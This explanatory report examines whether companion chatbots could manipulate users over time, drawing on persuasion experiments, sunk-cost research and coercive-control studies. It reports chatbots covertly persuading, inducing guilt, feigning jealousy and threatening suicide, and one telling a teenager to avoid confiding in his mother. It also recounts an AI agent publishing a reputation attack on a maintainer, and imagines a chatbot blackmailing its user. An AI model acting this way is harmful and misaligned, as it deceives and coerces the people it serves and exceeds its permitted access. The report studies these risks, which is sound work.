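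For one group, the assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so briefly and only when the subject fitted the conversation, such as when someone asked about jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the assistant. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

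Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question measure, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations.

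If small nudges accumulated, opinions should have drifted further each week, but seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect and no upward trend. Velez and colleagues also divided people into thirds by how often their earlier chats suggested the subject would come up. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. Long use of a familiar assistant was not enough to make repeated passing remarks persuasive.

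Still, the covert group had very little exposure. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and the rest saw it only a few times. Timing also explains part of the gap between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was about three times the overall figure.

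A companion chatbot could make its requests in any conversation because they concern its relationship with the user, so it would not have to wait for an opening like this. June can mention the goodnight message every night, but an assistant that kept returning to basic income would soon seem strange. Participants noticed even the few remarks they received. The covert group was slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

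The experiment also measured changes of opinion rather than agreement to requests. Nobody in the covert group agreed to anything along the way, so a later request had no earlier agreement to build on. A change of opinion is also a poor guide to what someone will agree to do. Daniel, for example, could go on believing that secrets are bad for a relationship and still agree to keep one. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18 and could easily have been due to chance.

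Velez and colleagues' result makes it less likely that repetition alone will gradually persuade someone. It doesn't show whether a person who has agreed to four of a companion's requests is more likely to agree to a fifth.

### A week of conversation before the request

One small experiment put a request at the end of a developing relationship. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, tested whether language models could take over the trust-building part of romance fraud, in which criminals befriend people online before taking their money. Volunteers texted two partners every day for a week, believing both were human. One was a trained university staff member, and the other was a language model with a stable persona and a memory of earlier days' conversations. The conversations were friendly, not romantic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

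Participants trusted the language model more than the human partner (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be unlikely if both inspired equal trust). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the one in how reliable the partners seemed could have been chance. Participants also sent the model well over half of their messages. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% and the human partner 18%.

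With 22 participants, that is a difference of about six people. The model also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. The staff members had only six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work, so they may have been less persuasive than an experienced fraudster.

For a companion chatbot, the more serious problem is that no group received the final request without the week of conversation. Perhaps 46% would have installed the app on the first day if a friendly stranger had asked. Even if the week did help, the experiment could not show whether people installed the app because they had agreed to earlier requests or because they had come to like their partner. The participants also didn't know they were talking to software, as users of companion apps generally do.

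### Influence in the other direction

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how a chatbot and a person influence each other. They asked 266 people for their views on a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants then debated the topic with a chatbot that had taken its own position, while others read a fixed statement.

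People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user made both shifts larger. Both were most likely to change position in exchanges where the user told a personal story. These shifts happened in one sitting, and a companion chatbot with session memory would have far more personal information to adapt to.

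Such a chatbot could end up making a request that began with the user. In the second week, Daniel might mention that his girlfriend would never understand about June. The chatbot might first suggest that he talk to her, then gradually come to agree with him, and by the fifth week propose that they keep the relationship secret. The secrecy would look like June's idea to someone who read only the last conversation.

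This also makes the history effect harder to measure. A chatbot that is free to adapt may ask more of users who seem willing and less of those who hesitate. People who were agreeable from the start would then receive the largest requests, which is another form of selection. To avoid this, experimenters would have to fix the wording and timing of every request in advance and let the chatbot generate only the conversation in between.

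## Do people stay because of what they have already put in?

People sometimes continue with something because they have already put money or effort into it, even when stopping would be better for them. The effect is usually modest. Researchers have not yet isolated it among users of companion chatbots, which is hard to do because someone with a year of shared history may have a good reason to stay.

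A sunk cost is time, money or effort that a person has spent and cannot recover. Suppose Daniel has paid $20 for a month with the chatbot June and is bored with it by the second week. The money is gone whether or not he opens the app tonight, so it gives him no reason to open it. If he opens it anyway because he doesn't want to waste the $20, he is showing the sunk cost effect.

### Theatre tickets and unfinished planes

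The best-known demonstration took place at a university box office. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket either the normal $15 or a discounted $13 or $8. Everyone had asked for a ticket before hearing about a discount, so those who paid more were not keener on theatre to begin with. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples, then counted the tickets that the other 54 used.

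| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than people with either discount. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences in the first half reached statistical significance only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in one direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests give p-values of about .07 and .08. It is also odd that a $2 discount cut attendance as much as a $7 discount did, since a person who saved $7 had much less to waste.

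Arkes and Blumer also gave students imaginary choices. In one, the student has bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, discovers they fall on the same weekend, and expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. But when other students imagined winning a free choice between the same trips, 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip. These students had paid nothing, so a sunk cost cannot explain their choice. Perhaps they doubted that a trip at half the price would really be more fun.

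A scenario about an aircraft company produced a much larger effect. The company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, and the work is 90% complete when a competitor starts selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said the company should spend the last 10% of the money. In another version, the company had not started and an employee suggested spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

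Some of that gap may reflect sound judgment. A company that is 90% finished gets a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while a company starting from nothing might get only a cheap plane for that amount. Arkes and Blumer tried to remove this difference by raising the price of the unstarted plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. The planes were then comparable, but the unstarted one cost ten times as much to complete, so neither version holds both the quality of the plane and the remaining cost constant. June's case has the same difficulty, because past effort often leaves behind something useful.

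### Why a loss can keep people going

Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid feeling wasteful. In another of their scenarios, a student has two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and must throw one away. Most respondents had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one.

They also borrow an explanation from the economist Richard Thaler. It is based on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose a football game gives 4 units of pleasure, but going means facing a snowstorm, which counts as a loss of 16. If the pain of a loss is its square root, the storm causes 4 units of pain. Someone with a free ticket then gains nothing overall by going and nothing by staying at home.

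If someone has paid for the ticket, a loss of 9, staying at home leaves 3 units of pain. Going adds the loss from the storm, which brings the total loss to 25 and the pain to 5 units, but the game gives 4 units of pleasure. The person drives through the snow because going comes to −1 and staying comes to −3.

The football game finding has also held up in a large replication. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples a similar question. People who imagined having paid for their ticket were more inclined to go than people who imagined getting it free, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

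### Where the effect holds up

Whether the sunk cost effect appears depends partly on the decision. Sometimes people have already paid in full and only have to decide whether to use what they bought, as with the theatre tickets. Other times they must decide whether to spend more to finish something, as with the plane. Pooled results from 98 comparisons published between 1976 and 2013 show the effect in both cases, and it was stronger among younger people. Training in economics did not clearly reduce it. For things already paid for, the effect weakened with time, which fits the theatre results.

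If the same fading applies to companion apps, a yearly subscription would keep Daniel coming back mostly in the first months. If he paid monthly, each charge would renew his wish not to waste the money.

Experiments with real money and products have been less consistent. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold water purifier to households in Zambia at varying prices and found no evidence that paying more led people to use it more. Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, had people play a computer game in which they paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to keep digging.

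Escalation of commitment is a related tendency to put more into a course of action after it has started to fail. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students played an executive allocating research money between a company's divisions. Students who had picked a division themselves gave it more money after learning that it had done badly than after learning that it had done well. Staw's explanation was that they wanted to justify their original choice, so responsibility matters as well as the amount spent.

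This result has held up less well than the football scenario. Białek and colleagues (2021) repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation; participants gave more to the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered (its plan was fixed in advance), found partial support. So it would be rash to assume that Daniel will pay more for June after a bad month just because he chose June himself.

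The sunk cost effect also differs from the compliance effects in the earlier experiments because, as Arkes and Blumer point out, it doesn't require anyone to make a request. The theatre did not remind its subscribers of the $15. A companion chatbot could combine the two effects, for instance by mentioning how many evenings Daniel has spent with it just before asking him to renew.

### The investment model

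Relationship researchers have their own account of why people stay. Caryl Rusbult introduced the investment model in 1980 to explain why some people remain committed to partners who don't make them very happy. In its simplest form:

**Commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives**

Researchers measure each term with a questionnaire. Satisfaction is how good the relationship is compared with what the person expects from one. Quality of alternatives is how appealing it would be to have another partner, rely on friends or be alone. Investments are things tied to the relationship that would be lost or worth less if it ended, such as shared friends, memories, a home and years of effort. Commitment is the intention to stay and the wish for the relationship to last.

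The equation shows the direction of each influence, and researchers estimate the weights from data. Le and Agnew (2003), in *Commitment and Its Theorized Determinants*, combined 52 studies with 11,582 participants. Commitment correlated .68 with satisfaction, −.48 with the quality of alternatives and .46 with investments. Together they accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in commitment. Less committed people were more likely to break up later.

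Satisfaction is the strongest of the three, so if someone stays with a partner, the first guess should be that they like the relationship. The .46 correlation for investments is still substantial, but it does not show that investing makes people committed. Committed people also invest more, moving in together and making plans because they expect to stay.

Investments in this model differ from sunk costs. A typical questionnaire item asks whether people have put a great deal into the relationship that they would lose if it ended, so it covers both what they have already put in and what they stand to lose. Someone who agrees may be reluctant to waste ten years, or may not want to lose the house.

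To separate the two, researchers have to vary past investment directly. Rego, Arantes and Magalhães (2018) did this with imaginary relationships in *Is There a Sunk Cost Effect in Committed Relationships?* In their first experiment, people were more likely to say they would stay in an unhappy relationship if they had already invested money or effort in it, but not if they had invested time. In the second, people were willing to invest more time in a relationship if they had already invested more time in it.

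The participants were responding to questions about invented partners, and people may behave differently when they are the ones who are unhappy. Money spent on a relationship also often buys something that lasts. Still, the experiments suggest that the sunk cost effect can apply to relationships as well as theatre tickets. The evidence is less consistent for time than for money, and Daniel has put in far more time.

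### Weddings, pregnancies and six weeks of training

Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick applied the investment model to 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika chatbots. The participants, aged 16 to 72, answered open-ended questions in an online survey, and the researchers looked for recurring themes. In *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI*, Petrova (2025) describes role-played weddings and pregnancies, which the researchers treated as investments like those in human relationships. Participants had also confided past trauma, suicidal thoughts and sexual fantasies.

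Some investments had obvious practical value. In The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*, a 45-year-old woman says it took her six weeks to get her Replika to treat her the way she likes. In *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm*, Pan, Fortunati and Edwards found that members of an online Replika community put a great deal of thought and feeling into training their chatbots.

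Participants mostly compared Replika with people when judging their alternatives. A 37-year-old woman said her chatbot made her feel wanted in a way her exes had not. A 54-year-old man said his met a need that his wife no longer regularly met, and a 51-year-old man didn't believe he could have the same love with a human. If these users see people as poor alternatives, the model predicts high commitment even without counting what they have invested. But a rival app might be a closer substitute than a person, and someone could easily prefer chatbots to dating without caring much which company supplies them.

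The participants were also satisfied. The Debrief quotes a 28-year-old who could think of no good reason to give up her chatbot. The answers therefore include all three factors in the model, so it plausibly describes these relationships, but they cannot show how much each factor contributes.

The researchers recruited people from Replika communities on Facebook and Reddit who identified as being in a romance with the chatbot. People who had invested heavily and then left were unlikely to take part, so the survey can't show whether investment predicts staying. It also took place at one point in time and did not allow follow-up questions. A role-played wedding might deepen a user's commitment, or it might express commitment the user already had. One man decided to marry his Replika after a 2023 update made it colder, while he was hoping its old personality would return. His commitment seems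 to have led to his investment at least as much as the reverse.

### What a scale of "emotional investment" measures

A newer questionnaire appears to offer a direct measurement. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally involved users of conversational AI in China and turned the interviews into survey statements. They then surveyed 673 people and based the main analysis on the 474 who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, split at random into two halves. In the first half, 20 statements fell into four groups: believing that the bond is real, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. In the second half, these four groups fitted the answers better than a single overall dimension did.

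Emotional investment therefore seems to be a distinct part of these bonds, though it overlaps considerably with the other three parts (correlations between .58 and .62). But the five statements used to measure it are about comforting the AI when it seems upset, confiding in it when distressed, and sharing daily life and successes with it. These are things someone does now, so the statements don't measure how much the person has already put in or what they would lose by leaving.

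The scale is a useful measure of emotional involvement, but a high score should not count as evidence of the sunk cost effect. A person could score high in the second week, before they had put much into the chatbot. Another could score low after two years because they had stopped confiding in it, yet still be paying for it because they did not want to waste the money they had already spent.

Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, also say that sunk cost helps keep one-sided bonds with media figures stable. They mention this as background to their study of AI romance and do not test it.

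### When staying makes sense

A trained persona and a store of shared history may be worth keeping. If Daniel would have to spend weeks explaining himself to a new chatbot, he faces a switching cost, because leaving would lose him something of future value. It is rational for him to take that into account, but the time he has already spent is a sunk cost and should not affect his decision.

Daniel and Mara, another invented user, have each spent $240 and about 180 hours on a companion over the past year. A rival app now offers an equally good chatbot for $10 a month instead of the $20 they pay now. Daniel can copy his chatbot's memory and character to the new app in a few minutes, but Mara can't copy hers and would need 30 hours to rebuild them. She would pay $5 an hour to avoid that work.

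| | Daniel | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | $240 and 180 hours | $240 and 180 hours |
| Saved over the next year by moving | $120 | $120 |
| Cost of rebuilding or copying | About $0 | $150 |
| Net result of moving | $120 better off | $30 worse off |

Mara should stay and Daniel should move, although they have spent the same amount. If both stay, the switching cost is enough to explain Mara's choice but not Daniel's. He may be trying not to waste the $240. He may also be attached to June in particular, in which case a cheaper chatbot with the same memories would not feel like a replacement.

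Attachment is a bond with one particular companion, and its usual sign is distress when contact ends. It overlaps with switching cost, since grief is also a real future loss. The difference is whether something equally useful would do instead. An experimenter could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change, with everything else the same | Sunk cost | Switching cost | Attachment |
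|---|---|---|---|
| A random discount halved what Daniel paid last year | He is more likely to leave | No difference | No difference |
| June's memory and character become easy to copy | No difference | He is more likely to leave | Little difference, unless he accepts the copy as June |
| June is unavailable for a week, with an equally good chatbot in its place | Little distress | Little distress | Clear distress |

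Like the theatre discount, this one changes how much people have paid without changing what they have. Time is much harder to vary this way, because someone who has talked to June for 180 hours also has a richer history with it than someone who has talked for ten. Researchers could have one group write a character and its memories, then give the finished version to both groups. But people who write a character may grow fond of it, so researchers would also have to measure how much each group liked the result.

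Copying is also an imperfect test, because users disagree about what counts as the same companion. Wang and colleagues quote a woman who had been with her AI partner, Warm, for six months. She felt that he remained himself even when the underlying model changed and he began to speak quite differently. If she took Warm to another app, she might be deeply attached to him and not at all to the company. The week of separation would be a better test for her.

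### What the evidence on users suggests

The closest thing to a test of past investment is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had quit. Neither how long people had used the chatbot before the first survey (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.35) nor how much they had told it about themselves predicted who stayed. More intense use did predict staying, with each one-unit increase in the intensity score nearly doubling the odds.

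If the time people had already put in made them stay, longer-standing users should have been more likely to stay. The result counts against a large effect, but the confidence interval is consistent with a modest one. Intensity of use is also hard to interpret, because heavy users have put more into the chatbot and probably enjoy it more too. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not complete the second survey, and if those who had quit were harder to reach, the results could misrepresent who leaves.

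Some users' accounts fit attachment or future value better than sunk cost. Ten of the 52 people whom Chen and colleagues interviewed said they would retrain their AI from scratch if it became unavailable. Retraining cannot recover the original effort, so these users must have wanted what it would give them. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes people in AI romances who design characters, write prompts and grieve when an update erases memories. Users can easily save and reuse their prompts but may be unable to replace lost memories.

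Users may also lose less by switching than they expect. People in Hwang and colleagues' study came to see a generic chatbot much as they saw their own companion, so part of what makes a companion feel close may come from the user and carry over to a new chatbot. However, they had not given up their companions to use the generic one.

Telling June a secret in the third week could keep Daniel there in any of the three ways. It took courage that he can't get back, it makes June's later replies more useful to him, and it may make him feel closer to June. The operator has most control over the usefulness. If it keeps the history in a form that no other app can read, Daniel would lose more by leaving after each further disclosure, and he could stay for that reason alone without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

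## What does coercive control research describe, and how much of it fits a chatbot?

Coercive control is a continuing pattern of acts by which one person dominates another and restricts their freedom. A controlling partner deliberately makes it hard to leave. Leaving a companion chatbot can also be hard, because the user may lose a trained persona or a year of shared history. A chatbot can reproduce the parts of coercive control that work through conversation, such as messages that induce guilt, express jealousy or disparage the user's friends. But it usually lacks the control over a person's body, home and money that makes a controlling partner so hard to leave.

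### One pattern instead of many incidents

The concept owes most to Evan Stark, a sociologist who co-founded an early shelter for battered women. Stark's *Coercive Control* (2009) describes men who regulate their partners' dress, speech and work, and use food logs to check what they eat. A guide from the Canadian shelter association BCSTH, also titled *Coercive Control* (2022), quotes him on how such men monitor women by going through their phone messages, computers, drawers and handbags. Coercive control also includes isolation from friends and family, humiliation and threats.

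Any one of these acts can look minor. A man who asks where his partner is may be worried about her. The question means something else if he asks it every hour, has driven away her friends and gets angry when she is slow to answer. Stark calls the result a "condition of unfreedom". Stark and Hester (2019) explain in *Coercive Control* that it combines coercion, which uses force or threats to get a particular response, with control, which secures obedience indirectly through deprivation, exploitation and rules.

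People who look at each act separately can miss the pattern. Stark and Hester cite research in Northumberland, England, where police treated every complaint of domestic abuse as a new case. A man was no more likely to face criminal punishment after his 50th offence than after his first.

Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps a third of coercive control cases include no notable violent incidents, but victims in these cases can still be in danger. They describe a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high control but little or no physical violence during the marriage. Their husbands could have become physically violent at any time, which a chatbot cannot do.

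### The offence in England and Wales

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes controlling or coercive behaviour a crime. It has four elements:

1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way towards another person.
2. The two were "personally connected", for example as spouses, relatives or people in an intimate personal relationship.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect. Either the other person feared violence on at least two occasions, or they suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their usual daily activities.
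4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that the behaviour would have a serious effect.

The maximum sentence for controlling or coercive behaviour is five years in prison. The offence originally covered only current partners and certain family members, but since 5 April 2023 the definition of "personally connected" has included former partners (Odysseos, 2023, *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*). A defendant can argue that they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and that they behaved reasonably, but not if they made the person fear violence.

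Because of the words "ought to have known", prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted to dominate anyone. They can instead show that a reasonable person with the same information would have foreseen the serious effect.

June's five requests would fall well short of this offence even if June were human. Daniel is not afraid or distressed, and apart from half an hour each evening, his days go on much as before.

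### What happened to the prisoners of war

Before Stark, writers used "coercive control" to describe the treatment of hostages and prisoners of war, according to *Women Are Safe Only When They Are Free and Equal*. Albert Biderman published an influential study of such treatment, *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, in 1957. He worked on the US Air Force's interviews with 235 airmen who had returned from Chinese captivity after the Korean War. Their captors had tried to make about half of them confess to crimes they had not committed.

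Biderman sorted the captors' methods into eight groups: isolation, control over what the prisoner could see and think about, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial demands. The last most resembles the foot-in-the-door effect. Captors enforced rules about tiny details and made prisoners write, and Biderman thought this built a habit of compliance. If so, Daniel's goodnight messages could matter because they get him used to doing what June asks.

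Biderman did not test this idea. He inferred the methods' purposes from their apparent effects, and warned that the captors may have thought about them differently. The interviews cannot show what the trivial demands contributed, because no group of prisoners faced the other seven methods without them. The eight methods were also not stages, so they are not evidence that captors worked up from small demands to large ones.

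The slow approach may have been inefficient. Chinese interrogators seldom said exactly what they wanted and left prisoners to work out what an acceptable confession would contain. In one case this went on for two years. Biderman thought explicit demands would have worked much faster. He noted that North Korean interrogators, who apparently had not learned the Chinese method, got false confessions sooner.

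Systematic attempts to get a confession rarely included physical violence, and those that did were especially likely to fail. But Biderman thought the constant fear of violence played an important role. None of the few men who went through the full process behaved entirely as their captors wanted. Almost all complied somewhat but resisted more, although they could not leave and their captors controlled their food and sleep, which is much more leverage than June has over Daniel.

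### When abuse comes and goes

Occasional favours are also central to the theory of traumatic bonding, which holds that people can become strongly attached to someone who abuses them intermittently and has much more power than they do. Dutton and Painter tested the theory with 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had included physical violence (*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, 1993). The women completed interviews and questionnaires soon after leaving and again six months later.

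Dutton and Painter found that people's attachment to abusive former partners had fallen by only about 27% after six months. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point. Intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

That is a strong statistical relationship, but it does not show that intermittent abuse caused the attachment. The women described the abuse after leaving, and those who still missed their partners may have remembered more good periods. All of them had experienced abuse, so the study could not compare their attachment with what people feel after leaving an ordinary relationship. *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia entry, says researchers have not studied lasting affection for an abuser rigorously enough for definitive findings.

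The theory is a poor fit for a companion that is warm every day. It would be more relevant if June were affectionate one week and cruel the next, or if an operator made the chatbot's affection depend on payment. Even then, Daniel would not face the difference in physical and financial power that many of these women faced.

### Do the demands really grow step by step?

Accounts of grooming and romance fraud often describe a sequence. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes the grooming of children as an adult building trust and an emotional connection with a child in order to abuse or exploit them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) summarises the British government's 2023 Online Fraud Charter, which describes romance fraud as criminals contacting people online, convincing them that the relationship is genuine and then making emotional appeals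 for money.

Survivors of domestic abuse described something similar in the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims*. The women recalled intense affection at first, followed by coercion and abuse. The men had talked about their own traumatic childhoods to get the women to talk about theirs, and later used what they learned to control them. Daniel's secret could make him vulnerable in the same way.

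These sequences may not be examples of the foot-in-the-door effect. Early on, the abuser mostly gives affection and attention, so the target may agree to later demands out of trust or love, whether or not they agreed to smaller ones first. The romance-fraud experiment had the same ambiguity.

Most of the evidence that control grows is also retrospective. Stark and Hester describe interviews with divorcing mothers, separated for about eight months on average, who said that controlling behaviour was present early in the relationship and increased over time. Someone who knows how a relationship ended may see warning signs in events that seemed unimportant when they happened. This makes the timing and size of each step hard to establish, though the account may still be accurate.

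Interviews with survivors also leave out the relationships in which nothing worse followed. Suppose 100 people have partners who make a jealous demand in the first month, and 20 of those partners go on to dominate them. Researchers who interviewed only those 20 people would hear about an early demand in every case, even though the other 80 partners went no further. To learn how well a small demand predicts a large one, researchers would have to follow couples from the start.

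Restriction can grow without domination. In the research on divorcing mothers, the most common pattern was "constraint through commitment", in which one or both spouses limited themselves or each other to keep the marriage going. Only a minority of the situations involved "constraint through force". A person who gives up evenings with friends for a chatbot could be limiting themselves out of a similar commitment.

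Companion apps could provide better evidence on this question than human relationships do, because their logs can show what each side wrote and when. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversation histories donated by Replika and Character.AI users. They found harm linked to the relationship with the chatbot in 10.5% of the histories, but loss of autonomy in only two. However, many histories were too short to show gradual change. Among donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours. The researchers also had only the chats, so they could not see whether someone had stopped answering calls from friends.

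### Comparing the elements

Most of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion on Character.AI told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she wanted to break up, it said it would kill itself if she left. Another woman's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

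These are recognisable controlling behaviours, and the second woman changed how she spoke because of them. But neither chatbot could enforce anything. The first woman could still wear the dress, and she ended the relationship even though the suicide threat frightened her.

The table compares a controlling partner with an ordinary companion app, and with one that can also access the user's accounts and devices. The last column lists possibilities, not things companion apps are known to do.

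| Element | Controlling partner | Ordinary companion chatbot | Chatbot with access to accounts and devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Drives friends away or keeps the person at home | Criticises family, acts jealous or asks for secrecy | Declines invitations or blocks contacts |
| Monitoring | Searches phones and belongings, or follows the person | Asks questions and stores the answers | Reads messages, location and bank records |
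| Regulation of daily life | Sets rules and punishes disobedience | Gives instructions but cannot enforce them | Changes calendars, orders or device settings |
| Degradation | Humiliates the person in private or in public | Insults the user in the chat | Sends humiliating material to other people |
| Threats | Can threaten violence and carry it out | Can threaten to leave or "die" | Can threaten to reveal a secret and carry it out |
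| Hold over resources | May control housing, income or time with children | Usually controls only the chat history and persona | Spends money or locks the user out of accounts |
| Response to leaving | May stalk, assault or threaten the person | Pleads, induces guilt or sends notifications | Contacts the user or their friends elsewhere |

Isolation is the part of coercive control that most closely fits a chatbot, because a partner can also turn someone against their family just by talking. McGlynn and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In one message, the chatbot told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. A message like this can do serious harm without any threat, especially to someone who already feels alone.

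The comparison is weakest for threats and resources. A person who leaves a violent partner may need somewhere to live, a court order and a plan for their children, whereas Daniel can delete an app, though he may still find that hard. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but felt drawn back because the characters seemed so lifelike. His attachment could be a serious problem, but he did not have to fear what Kindroid would do to him if he left.

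### What wider access would change

Some apps can already send messages first, which is the smallest of these changes. This lets a chatbot interrupt time the user meant to spend elsewhere, as with the woman visiting her boyfriend, though she could still turn off the notifications.

It would matter more if Daniel let June buy things for him, because June could then renew its own subscription or upgrade to a more expensive plan without asking each time. This would give the operator a little control over his money. How much would depend partly on whether the app had a spending limit and whether he could cancel a payment.

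Access to Daniel's other accounts would make the biggest difference because June could then credibly threaten to expose his secret. June cannot reveal what he told it in the third week if it can only talk to him, but with access to his email, it could send the secret to his girlfriend and tell her that he has been hiding his relationship with June. It could then use what it gained from the third and fifth requests to pressure him into accepting any later one, even if he no longer felt committed.

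Blackmail is a risk even if a companion app isn't designed for it. McGlynn and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of a software project rejected a contribution from an AI agent (a system that can take actions by itself). The agent searched the web for personal information about him and published a blog post attacking his reputation to pressure him. It was not a companion chatbot, but the incident shows that software with web access can pressure someone outside a conversation.

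### Is "coercive control" the right term?

McGlynn and colleagues apply the term coercive control to some chatbot behaviour, including excessive affection early on, encouragement to withdraw from other people, and attempts to make users feel guilty for leaving. All of these would be warning signs in a human partner. On this view, the pattern and its effect on the user's freedom matter more than intent, because someone who has lost touch with their friends is less free whether or not anyone planned it. Section 76 gives this view some support, since prosecutors do not have to prove a wish to dominate.

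Other definitions assume a person who acts with a purpose. *Women Are Safe Only When They Are Free and Equal* gives Stark's definition as "malevolent conduct over time" by someone seeking personal gain. An editor's note to Stark's *Dangers of Dangerousness Assessment* (2013) describes an inner compulsion to dominate a victim's mind, body and soul. British guidance for professionals, Procedures Online's *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, calls the behaviour a "purposeful pattern". June gains nothing obvious from Daniel's obedience, although its operator could profit from his subscription.

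Stark was cautious even about applying the concept to same-sex couples. He saw men's control of women as inseparable from sexual inequality, and thought too little was known about how control worked in other relationships. A British survey of 746 LGBT people later found that coercive control occurs in same-sex relationships and that people experience it in similar ways. This is a good reason to extend the term to these couples, but they are still two people who can hurt each other and may share a home.

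The broader use of the term can also obscure the pattern. McGlynn and colleagues list "You're leaving already?" as an example of chatbot-driven coercive control, although they acknowledge that the cumulative pattern makes behaviour abusive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is more specific, treating coercive restraint as one of six tactics that chatbots use when people say goodbye. A study of Replika conversations, summarised by Iyer in *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (2025), puts coercive control in the same category as disregard and infidelity. If the term covers every clingy goodbye, it no longer distinguishes an irritating app from a relationship that someone is afraid to leave.

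For most companion apps, naming the specific behaviour, such as inducing guilt or discouraging contact with friends, is more accurate than calling it "coercive control". Researchers can look for these acts in a chat log without deciding whether the user is trapped. "Coercive control" fits better when a person or company has real power over the user and exercises it through the chatbot.

### Who would be responsible?

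The operator is the obvious candidate, since it chooses and can change the chatbot's instructions. It might want only longer visits and more subscriptions, but it could also learn from complaints or chat logs that its chatbot was frightening people. If it then changed nothing, the harm would be hard to describe as an accident.

Section 76 still fits this situation badly. McGlynn and colleagues think a chatbot's behaviour and its effect on a user could match the offence quite well, but they doubt that a chatbot and a user could be "personally connected". It also makes little sense to ask what a chatbot knew or ought to have known. As they described the law in March 2026, the company could generally be convicted only if a sufficiently senior person within it had committed the crime.

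Civil law may offer another route. McGlynn and colleagues cite a case in which British Gas sent threatening letters to a former customer, apparently because of a computer fault. The Court of Appeal found that the company could be liable for harassment. Courts would still have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's messages.

Responsibility may sometimes be divided between a character's creator and the operator. A user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The woman did not know the book, and the companion seemed like a gentleman at first. The creator may have wanted a dark story, but the operator decided to offer the character to someone who did not know what to expect.

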